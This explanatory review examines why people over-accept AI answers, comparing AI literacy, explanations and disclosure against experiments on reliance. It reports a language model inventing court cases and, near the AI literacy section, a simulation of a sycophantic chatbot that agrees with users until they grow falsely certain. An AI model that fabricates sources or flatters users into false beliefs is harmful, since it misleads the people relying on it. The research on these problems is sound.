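# Reducing unwarranted AI authority: AI literacy, explanations and disclosure compared

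## What is unwarranted AI authority, and how is it measured?

An AI system has unwarranted authority when people accept its answers more readily than its reliability justifies. For example, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes how lawyers submitted a court brief citing six cases that did not exist. A large language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT, had made up the cases, and the lawyers did not know. They had the skills to check, since lawyers look up cases routinely, and a legal database shows within minutes whether a case exists.

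It is hard to say how often this happens. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to sort 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI. Reports in which people had relied on a system without adequate checking grew in number between 2015 and 2025, as AI spread, and remained a sustained share of the total. But the database holds only what somebody thought worth reporting, and Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the known harms from language models are often isolated cases, so estimating rates requires experiments.

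The remedies proposed most often are teaching people how AI systems work and fail, having the system explain its answers, and telling people that an answer comes from an AI and may be wrong. Some researchers favour making people commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. Judging any of these remedies requires counting both the wrong answers that people still accept and the right answers that they now reject. A warning that frightened every lawyer away from chatbots would have kept the six cases out of the brief, but it would also have deprived those lawyers of every correct answer they might have had.

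### When deference is reasonable

People defer to an AI system when they adopt its answer because the system gave it, without judging the answer on its merits. Deference itself is normal. Patients defer to doctors and companies defer to auditors, mostly without being able to follow the reasoning, and they would do worse if they tried to work everything out themselves.

Philosophers call a source that merits deference an epistemic authority. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) adopts Christoph Jäger's definition. Roughly, a source is an epistemic authority for a person, in a given domain and at a given time, if it is in a much better position than the person to reach the truth there, it is able and prepared to help, and the person correctly believes all this. A system may therefore be an authority on skin lesions but not on case law, or for a layperson but not for a dermatologist. The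 system must actually be in a better position, so a person's belief that it knows better is not enough. AI authority is unwarranted when people defer to a system more than its reliability on the question at hand justifies.

Philosophers disagree about whether a program can be an authority. Some accounts require an authority to hold beliefs and be able to communicate its reasons. Lange rejects the accounts that require beliefs, because it seems clear to him that some AI systems are already authorities, for instance in medical diagnosis. The dispute matters little for the experimental work, since people defer to chatbots whether or not chatbots count as authorities.

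Linda Zagzebski has argued that when a source qualifies as an authority, its verdict should preempt one's own reasons, which means that it should replace them rather than be weighed alongside them. Lange formulates a version of this view for machines, called AI Preemptionism, before rejecting it. The best argument for it concerns track records. If an AI system answers 90% of some class of questions correctly, and a user answers 70% correctly and cannot tell which of the system's answers are wrong, the user will be right 90% of the time by always following the system. Overriding it on any random share of the questions lowers the user's expected accuracy. For example, a user who overrides it on a random fifth of them can expect to be right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86% of the time.

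The argument seems right for the case it describes, and Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), who approach the question from experimental research, reach the same conclusion in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. If a system's errors are random and nobody can detect them, people do best to always follow the system if it outperforms them on average, and otherwise to ignore it. If some of the errors are systematic and a person can learn to recognise them, judging case by case may work better than either policy, and the person and the system together may outperform either alone. Much of the dispute about preemption therefore depends on the factual question of whether the user has any information about when the system fails. The lawyers could have found such information in the database they did not consult.

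Lange has three objections to preemption. Philosophers have raised all of them against deference to human experts, but he thinks they are stronger when applied to machines. The first is that an authority may have overlooked something the layperson knows. When an opaque system has an excellent record, its users may assume it has already considered their reasons, and drop them. The second, which Lange takes from Jennifer Lackey, concerns people whose surroundings have taught them to trust bad authorities. If they replace their own reasons with an authority's verdicts, they lose the means of discovering that it is bad. Lange adds that AI systems can shape what people see in the first place, and that they lack the signs, such as hesitation, that help people notice when a human expert is wrong. The third objection is that a person who replaces reasons with a bare verdict may end up with no reasons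 at all. Lange's example is a doctor who adopts a system's diagnosis without knowing which features weighed most in it, and then stops consulting her own medical judgement.

These objections fit some systems better than others. A program that returns only a diagnosis does leave its user without reasons. A chatbot gives plenty of reasons and can also hedge, so the worry is whether its reasons and hedges have anything to do with the answer being right. The three objections don't refute the arithmetic of the 90% system, but they make it plausible that users will often be wrong about whether that arithmetic applies to their situation.

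Lange's own proposal belongs to a family of "total evidence" views, on which an authority's verdict is one weighty reason that a person adds to the others. In practice it amounts to a rule. The user defers by default, and withholds or revisits deference in four circumstances:

- the question lies outside the domain in which somebody has validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
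- a comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees;
- the user holds independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

This is closer to preemption than the label suggests, because where none of the four holds, the user defers. It also requires users to know a lot, including the system's tested domain, its track record and what other authorities think, and a chat window shows little of that. Lange accepts that few current systems would easily qualify as authorities. One can read the usual remedies as attempts to give users this missing knowledge, in a classroom or on the screen.

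### Trust, reliance and the two errors

Whether someone defers to an AI system depends on why they adopt its answer, which experimenters cannot see. They can only ask people about their attitude to the system or watch what they do with its answers. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisors, distinguishes trust, which is a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party, from reliance, which is acting on that party's advice. People can have one without the other. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a bank client who distrusts an advisor but still concludes that the advice is the best option available. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people also rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload.

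People's attitudes to AI are only loosely related to their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported a stronger inclination to rely on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (0.425), and the self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A remedy could therefore lower people's trust scores on a questionnaire without much changing how often they act on AI output, which is how six invented cases came before a court.

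Once researchers know which of a system's answers were right, they can sort the behaviour into four cells.

| | The AI's answer is right | The AI's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person accepts it | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| The person rejects it | Underreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence, is one of several psychological causes of overreliance. Algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice even when it is accurate, leads to underreliance.

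Overreliance is not quite the same as unwarranted authority, though the literature often treats them as one. A user of the 90% system who cannot tell when it is wrong is right to follow it every time, and will therefore accept all of its wrong answers, which count as overreliance. People can also overrely without deferring, when they read a wrong answer carefully and accept it because they find the argument convincing. Researchers count accepted errors because they can be counted. The count is evidence of unwarranted authority to the extent that people had some way to notice that the answer was wrong.

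### The standard experiment

Most experiments use the judge–advisor system, a design borrowed from research on advice between people. The participant is the judge, who makes the final decision, and the AI is the advisor. The participant first answers a question alone, such as whether a hotel review is genuine or fake, then sees the AI's answer and can keep or change their own. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experimental studies of appropriate reliance. Twenty collected an answer before showing the AI's advice. Four showed the advice from the start, and some of these used both designs.

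The first answer is there because agreement proves little. A participant who ends up with the AI's answer may have taken it from the AI, or may have held it all along. Schemmer and colleagues therefore leave out every case in which the first answer and the advice coincide. With a yes-or-no question there are eight possible combinations of right and wrong across the first answer, the advice and the final answer. Leaving out agreement removes four of them. These remain:

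| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The person correctly switched |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The person correctly held firm |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |

This measure leaves out participants who start out wrong, see the same wrong answer from the AI and stick to it, although the AI may well have reinforced the mistake. Older scoring methods, which use only the advice and the final answer, count the same case as overreliance. Two papers can therefore report different overreliance rates for identical behaviour, so readers comparing percentages across studies should first check which cases each study included.

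This design also affects the overreliance it measures, because asking for a first answer makes participants commit to a judgement before seeing the AI's, which is itself one of the proposed remedies. In ordinary use, most people type a question and read the reply, so they may well overrely more often than participants in these experiments, even if the participants and stakes were the same. Raees and Papangelis report that 20 of the 22 studies recruited lay people or crowd workers, and about half listed as a limitation that their tasks did not match the participants' expertise or stakes. In seven studies, the AI was simulated.

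Reliance is harder to measure in chatbot conversations. The judge–advisor design needs a question with a known answer and a clear moment when advice arrives, and a conversation often has neither. Users may rephrase their questions and use only parts of the replies. A reply may be partly right, and a question about a career or a relationship may have no right answer. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, the few studies of reliance on language models have mostly used true-or-false judgements of factual statements, where the old measures still apply. For open-ended use, they suggest comparing the user's draft with the finished text to see how much of the model's wording survives, asking later whether the user achieved what they wanted, and recording whether users click through to sources. Recording clicks comes closest to measuring authority, because a lawyer who looks up the cases a chatbot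 cites has stopped deferring to it, whatever the search turns up.

### Measures of reliance

Schemmer and colleagues condense the four remaining cases into two shares. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out their formulas, which in words are these:

> Relative AI reliance = cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switches to the right answer ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

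> Relative self-reliance = cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person holds firm ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and a person who always knew whether to trust the AI or themselves would score 1 on each. Among disagreements between the person and the AI, underreliance is 1 minus relative AI reliance, and overreliance is 1 minus relative self-reliance. Other papers use different denominators. One definition listed by Raees and Papangelis divides the number of cases in which a person abandoned a right answer by the number of all disagreements, including those in which the AI was right, so it gives a smaller figure for overreliance from the same data.

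The two shares need to be kept separate because they can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that showed examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that pointed to features of the case, meaning that participants took more of the good advice. They also lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation, meaning that participants took more of the bad advice. The size of both effects is uncertain, with intervals of 0.3% to 32.9% for the rise and 1.0% to 24.6% for the fall.

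Underreliance, or rejecting AI advice that is right, can be a larger problem than overreliance. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements on matters from skin cancer to fake headlines. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer in only 34% of cases where it was right, and kept their own in 80% of cases where it was wrong. People who had formed their own view mostly kept it, whether or not it was right. Many experimenters have nonetheless focused more on overreliance. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 13 used a measure named overreliance and 8 used one named underreliance, although 10 also used relative AI reliance, which captures underreliance under another name.

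Some questions have a number for an answer, and for these researchers use the weight of advice:

> Weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a participant guesses that a town has 40,000 inhabitants, sees an AI estimate of 60,000 and settles on 50,000. The weight of advice is the shift of 10,000 divided by the gap of 20,000 between the first guess and the advice, or 0.5. A participant who ignored the advice would score 0, and one who adopted it would score 1. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first guess, because the gap is zero. More seriously, whether a weight of 0.5 is good or bad depends on the true figure. If the town has 60,000 inhabitants, the participant should have moved further, and if it has 42,000, the move made the estimate worse.

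Two simpler measures, the agreement fraction (how often final answers match the AI's) and the switch fraction (how often people who disagreed at first switch to the AI's answer), also don't separate good advice from bad. The accuracy of the final answers, which 16 of the 22 studies report, does account for which answers are correct, but it combines the person's own skill, the quality of the AI and the person's judgement about when to follow its advice.

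### Telling right from wrong, and being willing to accept

A remedy can change both shares just by making people more or less willing to accept anything the AI offers, without making them better at telling its good answers from its bad ones. Signal detection theory separates a change in willingness from a change in the ability to tell good from bad. It originally described an observer who has to report whether a faint signal is present, and who says yes when the evidence passes some threshold. Berger and colleagues apply it to advice. In their account, a person judges how sound each piece of advice seems and accepts it if it seems sound enough. Right advice tends to seem sounder than wrong advice, but the two overlap considerably.

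Accepting right advice counts as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. If H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, the standard formulas, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives them, are:

> d′ = z(H) − z(F)

> c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(20%) is about −0.84. Sensitivity, d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the typical impressions made by right and wrong advice. A d′ of zero means the person cannot tell the two apart. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold, which is negative for someone who accepts advice readily and positive for someone who is reluctant. The formulas assume that impressions of right and wrong advice are equally spread out. Among cases of disagreement, H equals relative AI reliance, and F equals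 1 minus relative self-reliance.

An invented example shows why this is worthwhile. A paralegal answers yes-or-no questions about case law with the help of an AI system and disagrees with it on 200 of them. The system is right on 100 of these questions and she is right on the other 100. At first she accepts 80 of the system's right answers and 50 of its wrong ones. Her firm then adds an on-screen banner reminding staff that AI makes mistakes. She becomes warier and accepts 50 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. For comparison, the last row of the table shows what she would do if she had learned to spot errors and had otherwise kept her habits.

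| | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | d′ | c | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the banner | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.84 | −0.42 | 130 of 200 |
| With the banner | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.84 | +0.42 | 130 of 200 |
| If she could spot errors | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 1.68 | 0 | 160 of 200 |

Overreliance has dropped from 50% to 20%, so the banner would look like a success in a study that reported only this change. But underreliance has risen from 20% to 50%, and she gets the same number of questions right as before. The banner changed her threshold for accepting answers but not her sensitivity, so she is no better at telling which answers to doubt.

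Her score stayed the same only because the system was right in exactly half of the disagreements. If it were right in 300 of the 400 and her acceptance rates were unchanged, she would get 240 + 50 = 290 answers right before the banner and 150 + 80 = 230 with it, a loss of 60. If it were wrong in 300 of the 400, her score would instead rise from 230 to 290 with the banner. So whether general suspicion helps depends on how often the AI is right when it and the user disagree, which the user rarely knows. Better sensitivity at the same threshold helps in all three situations.

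Shifts of this kind also occur in real data, in either direction. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but their effect on whether people followed the advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice.

Sensitivity is also ambiguous, because a person can choose well in a disagreement for different reasons. They may know that the AI is weak on this sort of question, see a flaw in this particular answer, or know how solid their own first answer was. The formula for d′ doesn't distinguish between these reasons, and only the first two have much to do with understanding the AI. Remedies that teach the subject matter also change which cases are measured. A paralegal who takes a course in case law will give better first answers, so she will disagree with the system on different questions,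 and H and F will be calculated from different cases before and after the course.

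## Why do people accept AI answers they should question?

People may accept a wrong answer from an AI system because checking it takes effort, the answer is well written, the system seems friendly, they assume machines are impartial, or they trust other people less. The evidence for these causes is uneven. Experiments with more than a thousand participants have examined the role of effort, while the evidence that people turn to AI because they distrust humans comes from a study of 55 students. The cause matters because a lawyer who believes chatbots never invent cases needs different help from one who knows they do but is in a hurry.

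### Checking costs effort

Much of the appeal of chatbots is that they save work. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) summarises several comparisons with search engines. Kaiser and colleagues found that people who used ChatGPT for a search task visited fewer websites than people who used Google, and did no worse. Liang and colleagues found that people performed equally well with Bing Chat and Bing's ordinary search, but clicked less and felt more successful with the chat. Nobody could check everything anyway, since by one count the paper cites, 88% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking.

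So it is often sensible to leave an answer unchecked, unless checking would be easy and a mistake could have serious consequences, as was true for the lawyers who cited the six invented cases.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on whether people skip even easy checks. In three experiments with a total of 1,372 participants, Shaw and Nave found people adopting an AI system's answer without evaluating it, which they call "cognitive surrender". They contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about the result, as when using a calculator.

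### The cognitive surrender experiments

Participants answered seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Anyone who does the sum can catch the mistake without looking anything up, so people who accepted a wrong answer usually could have rejected it.

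A chatbot running on GPT-4o appeared next to each question, and participants could consult or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it randomly give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short justification. Participants then typed any answer they chose.

In the first experiment, 359 people answered questions in a university laboratory, 121 of them without a chatbot. The others could use a chatbot and opened it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they opened it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without a chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. People with one available got 71.0% right when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones.

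The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. Unlike judge–advisor experiments, Shaw and Nave's study didn't collect a first answer from participants, and the chatbot's wrong answers were ones people tend to come up with themselves. Since the group without a chatbot got 54% of the questions wrong, many of those who "followed" a wrong answer would probably have given it anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure, but it includes questions on which participants never opened the chatbot. If the chatbot made no difference to those, the whole 14.3-point fall comes from the 52.8% of questions on which participants opened it, and accuracy on those questions fell by roughly 27 percentage points.

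Having the chatbot also made people more confident. Their average confidence rating was 77.0%, compared with 65.3% in the group without a chatbot, and their confidence did not fall detectably with the number of wrong answers they received.

In the second experiment, about half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. The deadline had little effect on how much they deferred to the chatbot. They opened it on 49.9% of questions, compared with 53.9% without a deadline, and followed 72.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 74.6%. If people defer to save time, a deadline should increase both figures, but this one left less time both to think and to consult the chatbot. The deadline also made people less likely to reject a wrong answer and then find the right one.

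In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 online participants had a reason to be careful. They earned $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every question whether their answer was right.

| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the chatbot's right answers | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed the chatbot's wrong answers | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Correct when the chatbot was set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
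| Correct when the chatbot was set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Correct on one question with no chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

With pay and feedback, people followed fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones, whereas the paralegal's banner just made people suspicious. In signal-detection terms, sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.3 to 1.2, while the criterion moved only from −1.0 to −0.8, so most of the change was clearly in sensitivity. These values are not comparable with those from judge–advisor experiments because they include cases in which people would have agreed with the chatbot anyway.

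The most likely explanation is that people worked harder on the puzzles. Their accuracy on the question they answered without a chatbot rose by about 22 percentage points, as did the rate at which they rejected the chatbot's wrong answers. Someone who has solved the puzzle will notice when the chatbot gets it wrong. The feedback may also have taught participants that this chatbot was often wrong. Shaw and Nave introduced pay and feedback together, so we can't tell from their data how much each contributed. Even with both, people followed more than half of the wrong answers, and their accuracy was still about 36 points higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong, down from 38.

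Shaw and Nave infer surrender from the answers people gave, so their count may include participants who read the chatbot's justification and found it convincing. The chatbot was also wrong about half the time, presumably much more often than participants expected of ChatGPT. Some of their trust may have been reasonable given what they knew, at least at first.

If effort is the cause, people who enjoy thinking should be harder to mislead. Psychologists call this enjoyment "need for cognition" and measure it with a questionnaire. Across the three experiments, people with higher scores were more likely to reject a wrong answer and find the right one. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also reports that low need for cognition had the clearest link to being persuaded of all the traits on a questionnaire about susceptibility to persuasion. But people who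 enjoy thinking may also be better at puzzles, so these correlations are weaker evidence than the experiment with pay and feedback.

### Fluent, confident and long answers

People also judge answers by how they are written. Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed 301 Americans a language model's answers to questions ranging from high-school to professional level and asked how likely each answer was to be right (UC Irvine, 2025). Participants consistently overestimated the model's accuracy and were more confident in answers with longer explanations, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Saving effort does not easily explain this, because assessing the answers was the whole task.

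The conversational format may add to the effect. According to Yazan and colleagues, Anderl and colleagues found that people judged information more credible and were worse at detecting inaccuracies when it was presented in a conversation rather than in static text. In interviews and comments that Mayerhofer and colleagues collected, several people called a chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense".

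Judging people's answers by fluency makes some sense, because people who don't know an answer often hesitate or give few details. AI systems lack such signs, as Lange points out, so fluency is much less useful for judging their answers.

### Warm chatbots, with web search available

Yazan and colleagues tested whether people rely less on a chatbot when a search engine is readily available, and whether a friendly manner makes them rely on it more. Their 199 online participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were wrong. Some participants saw neutral answers, while others saw the same answers with "Amazing question!" at the start, emojis, and a cheerful offer to discuss the topic further at the end. Participants could click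 a button to see Google's results for the question or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

Participants still relied on the chatbot. Their odds of choosing the correct answer were about eight times higher when it was right than when it was wrong. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for every question and 63 for none, and whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether they checked. People who reported more trust in chatbots checked less, but they filled in the trust questionnaire afterwards, so the experiment may have influenced their answers.

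More visits to ordinary web pages did not predict more accurate answers. This is partly because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which online sources conflict, and had the chatbot give the most common misleading answer from the search results. A search that turns up the same mistake is a poor check, whereas a legal database would have exposed the invented cases the lawyers cited. The experiment therefore shows that access to search is not enough when sources disagree, but it provides little evidence about questions that a single search would settle.

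Participants who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest that checking one AI system against another may be a good strategy. But participants did no better on the questions where they used these tools more than they usually did, so people who consult a second AI system may simply be better at such questions.

When the chatbot was wrong, the odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high for the warm version as for the neutral one (p = 0.030). Yazan and colleagues stress that the effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers, but the estimate for right answers was almost as large (0.66 on the model's log-odds scale, against 0.72) and narrowly missed significance. It seems more likely that warmth made people readier to accept answers in general, not just wrong ones. The effect is also fragile, since it was not significant over all the questions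 and the warm chatbot did not detectably lower accuracy when it was wrong. The neutral chatbot may have been too similar for a clear test, as participants rated its warmth at 4.78 out of 7, compared with 5.66 for the warm one.

When asked afterwards how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 participants said they checked under certain conditions. The browser extension recorded only 54 who opened ordinary web pages for some questions and not for others. The difference is large, though the two counts don't measure quite the same thing, because a person can also check by asking another chatbot.

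Surveys that ask workers how often they check AI output record how people see their own habits. They cannot show whether the unchecked answers were wrong or whether the checks were any good. Tracking people may not give a typical sample either, because most of the people Yazan and colleagues recruited dropped out after learning about the extension.

### Machines as neutral judges

Some people accept an AI's decision because they think it has no feelings or interests that could bias it. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2026) reports six experiments on unfavourable decisions, with more than 2,500 participants. People were more likely to accept such a decision as fair, and less inclined to question or appeal it, when it came from an AI system than when it came from a person. The researchers attribute this to a belief that AI is less emotional and so more impartial.

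The six experiments are large enough together that chance is an unlikely explanation for their results, but they did not measure overreliance. There is no objectively correct answer to whether a rejection is fair, so accepting one is not necessarily a mistake. The reluctance to appeal is more worrying, because appeals let people check decisions, and a biased hiring tool will keep rejecting the same people if nobody questions its rejections.

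Other studies suggest that people can be critical of AI decisions. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, cite earlier research in which people saw AI-supported decisions as less fair, particularly when the outcome was bad for them. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer AI in Fairness-Related Decisions* reports an experiment with over 200 people in the UK and Germany. More than 60% preferred an AI system to a human for decisions about redistribution, yet participants rated the AI's decisions as less fair and less satisfying. Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?*, apparently about the same experiment, links the preference to a perceived lack of bias and adds that people reacted very negatively when an AI decision broke common principles of fairness. People may therefore choose an AI judge because they believe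 it is neutral, but still not accept whatever it decides.

Another experiment tested whether people believe an AI system that knows nothing about them. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) gave 238 people invented predictions about their future as investors, supposedly from AI, astrology or a personality assessment. Half received favourable predictions and half unfavourable ones. In the study's statistical model, the baseline validity rating for a favourable AI prediction was 5.10 out of 7. Astrology scored 0.66 points lower, while the personality assessment scored about the same as AI. People who believed the AI predictions also tended to believe the astrological ones.

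So invented content can seem credible when it comes from an AI system, though apparently no more than when it comes from a personality test. The sample was large enough to detect moderate differences between the sources. The link with astrology is harder to interpret, because each participant rated all three sources on the same scales, and some people give everything high ratings. Participants also had no way to check a prediction about their future and no decision to make with it. Unfavourable predictions scored 1.19 points lower than favourable ones, with no detectable difference between the sources, so if people do accept bad news more readily from a machine, that did not extend to believing its forecasts.

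### Distrust of people

Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas propose that people who distrust other people trust AI instead, and call this "deferred trust". They gave 55 psychology and nursing students at a Colombian university 30 situations, such as wanting to know when the light bulb was invented or wanting revenge. In each situation, the students chose to consult an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest. They chose adults 35% of the time and AI 28%, mostly preferring AI for factual questions and people for social and moral ones. Students who reported less trust in priests, peers and adults chose AI more often.

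This is weak evidence for deferred trust. The students had to choose one of five advisors, so AI would have gained some choices from those who avoided priests and peers even if nobody transferred any trust to it. With 55 people, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.27 to be distinguishable from zero, and the researchers put many traits into separate models for different situations and advisors. A sample like this can suggest an idea for a larger study, but it cannot establish how common the pattern is, let alone that distrust causes it. The students also never saw an answer from any advisor, so the study tested whom they would ask, not whether they would believe a wrong answer.

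### Which causes the remedies could reach

AI literacy training could correct the beliefs that fluent answers are accurate and that machines are neutral. It could also make checking quicker by teaching people where to look, but a person in a hurry would still have to want to check. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who said they knew terms such as "hallucination" and "token" were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, but not detectably more likely to open another source.

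Explanations could reduce the effort of checking an answer if they make mistakes easy to see. Researchers have developed this idea into an account of when explanations help, which weighs the effort of checking against its benefits. Explanations also make answers longer, and in Steyvers's experiments longer answers made people more confident. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave a reason for every wrong answer, and people still followed most of those answers.

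An AI label can inform only people who don't already know they are dealing with AI, and everyone in the chatbot experiments above knew. The label may even increase trust among people who think machines are impartial or who distrust the human alternative. A general warning could correct people who overestimate the system's accuracy, but it wouldn't help them decide which answers to check.

Making people commit to an answer first addresses effort most directly, because they have to do some of the thinking before they see the AI's answer. It also gives them something to compare with that answer. This should help most with puzzles like the bat and ball, where a little work reveals the mistake, and less with questions about plant species, where many people could only guess. None of the four remedies removes a chatbot's warmth, which its designers could change, or gives people a better reason to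 trust other people.

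## Does AI literacy training reduce deference?

Teaching people about AI usually makes them warier of it. There is less evidence that it helps them spot an AI system's wrong answers, and in one small experiment its clearest effect was to make pupils reject more of the right ones. Training that includes practice looks more promising than reading a text, but researchers have mostly measured outcomes other than whether people accept wrong answers.

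### Facts, practice and self-rated literacy

AI literacy includes knowing how AI systems work and fail, and being skilled at using and checking them. People can have the knowledge without the skill, or the skill without the knowledge. Many studies ask people to rate their own understanding of AI instead of measuring either, and these ratings partly reflect how confident people are.

Facts about AI are more useful when they help a person decide which answers to check. For example, someone who knows that ChatGPT tends to invent references when a request is very narrow has a reason to check some answers and not others. Knowing only that ChatGPT makes mistakes is a reason to doubt all of its answers equally, which doesn't help a person do better than always following or always ignoring the system.

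Ibrahim and colleagues want AI literacy programmes to correct particular misconceptions, such as the belief that a chatbot's explanation of its answer must be faithful and consistent. They also suggest giving the public simple summaries of how well a model is likely to perform, since few people know what a score of 85% on MMLU, a common benchmark for language models, means for their own questions. These summaries would give users some of the knowledge that Lange's rule for deference requires, but Ibrahim and colleagues did not test the proposal.

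A mathematical model shows why the kind of error matters. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates people who may become increasingly certain of something false as they talk to a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to agree with its user. Simulated users who suspected sycophancy, and estimated its extent as the conversation went on, became falsely certain much less often than users who suspected nothing. They found frequent sycophantic falsehoods fairly easy to detect, because these followed the user's own messages. Frequent falsehoods unrelated to the user's views were particularly hard to detect, because the users rarely had access to the truth. The six invented court cases were errors of this second kind, which leave no pattern in the conversation. The simulated users draw the best possible conclusions from what they see, so the model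 probably overstates how much an awareness campaign would help real people.

### Short texts about AI

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short text on 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of high school. A control group of 17 read a brief introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths. The other 19 read the same introduction, followed by an explanation of how ChatGPT predicts the next word, advice on writing prompts, and a list of its limitations with screenshots of real mistakes, some in simple maths and logic. They read for 4.3 minutes on average, compared with 0.9 minutes in the control group.

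Everyone then worked on eight maths puzzles meant for pupils four or five years younger. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of a real ChatGPT solution, and four of the eight solutions were wrong. Pupils first decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer. If they declined, they chose from four other answers, so a pupil who rejected a correct solution could no longer get that puzzle right.

| | Literacy text | Introduction only |
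|---|---|---|
| Accepted ChatGPT's wrong solutions | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected ChatGPT's right solutions | 36.8% | 19.1% |

Underreliance was 17.7 percentage points higher among pupils who had read the literacy text, a statistically significant difference (p = .025). Overreliance was 7.2 points lower among these pupils, but that difference was not significant.

The paper's title is stronger than this result supports. The means and standard deviations that Puppart and Aru report give a 95% confidence interval for the change in overreliance that runs from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 13. A text that prevented a quarter of all accepted errors could easily have produced these data. Puppart and Aru acknowledge that the sample is small and call for larger studies. They also suggest that any effect would probably not be large, but a sample of 36 pupils is too small to show that.

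A general aversion to ChatGPT seems the simplest explanation for the rise in underreliance, which puzzled the researchers. They reject it because aversion should have reduced overreliance too. But overreliance was lower in the group that read the text, though the difference could be due to chance.

Some of the wrong solutions contained mistakes that a careful reader could have seen. In a puzzle about a faulty scale, ChatGPT calculated that one object weighed −200 grams, and 19 of the 36 pupils accepted its answer. In a puzzle where four girls were 3, 8, 12 and 14 years old, it gave one girl's age as 6, and 21 pupils accepted that. Pupils in the literacy group had read a warning that ChatGPT can fail at simple maths, but evidently many of them did not check the maths. The literacy group also took no longer to decide than the control group. Both averaged about 1.6 minutes per puzzle.

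The test gave pupils little opportunity to use what they had read. The text advised asking ChatGPT the same question several times, asking for its reasoning and looking up facts elsewhere, but the pupils had a fixed screenshot that already included the reasoning. Knowing more about ChatGPT does not help people much with an answer they cannot check, and many pupils could not work through the puzzle, which was the only check available. Pupils rejected a wrong solution 69 times and then found the right answer only 22 times (32%), when guessing among the four options would have given 25%.

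Pupils who had read the literacy text said they had learned how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but they did not report learning significantly more about its limitations than the control group. They may already have known that it makes mistakes. Puppart and Aru excluded five pupils who read the text in under 30 seconds. Some pupils in any class will skim, so the text might have even less effect in ordinary use.

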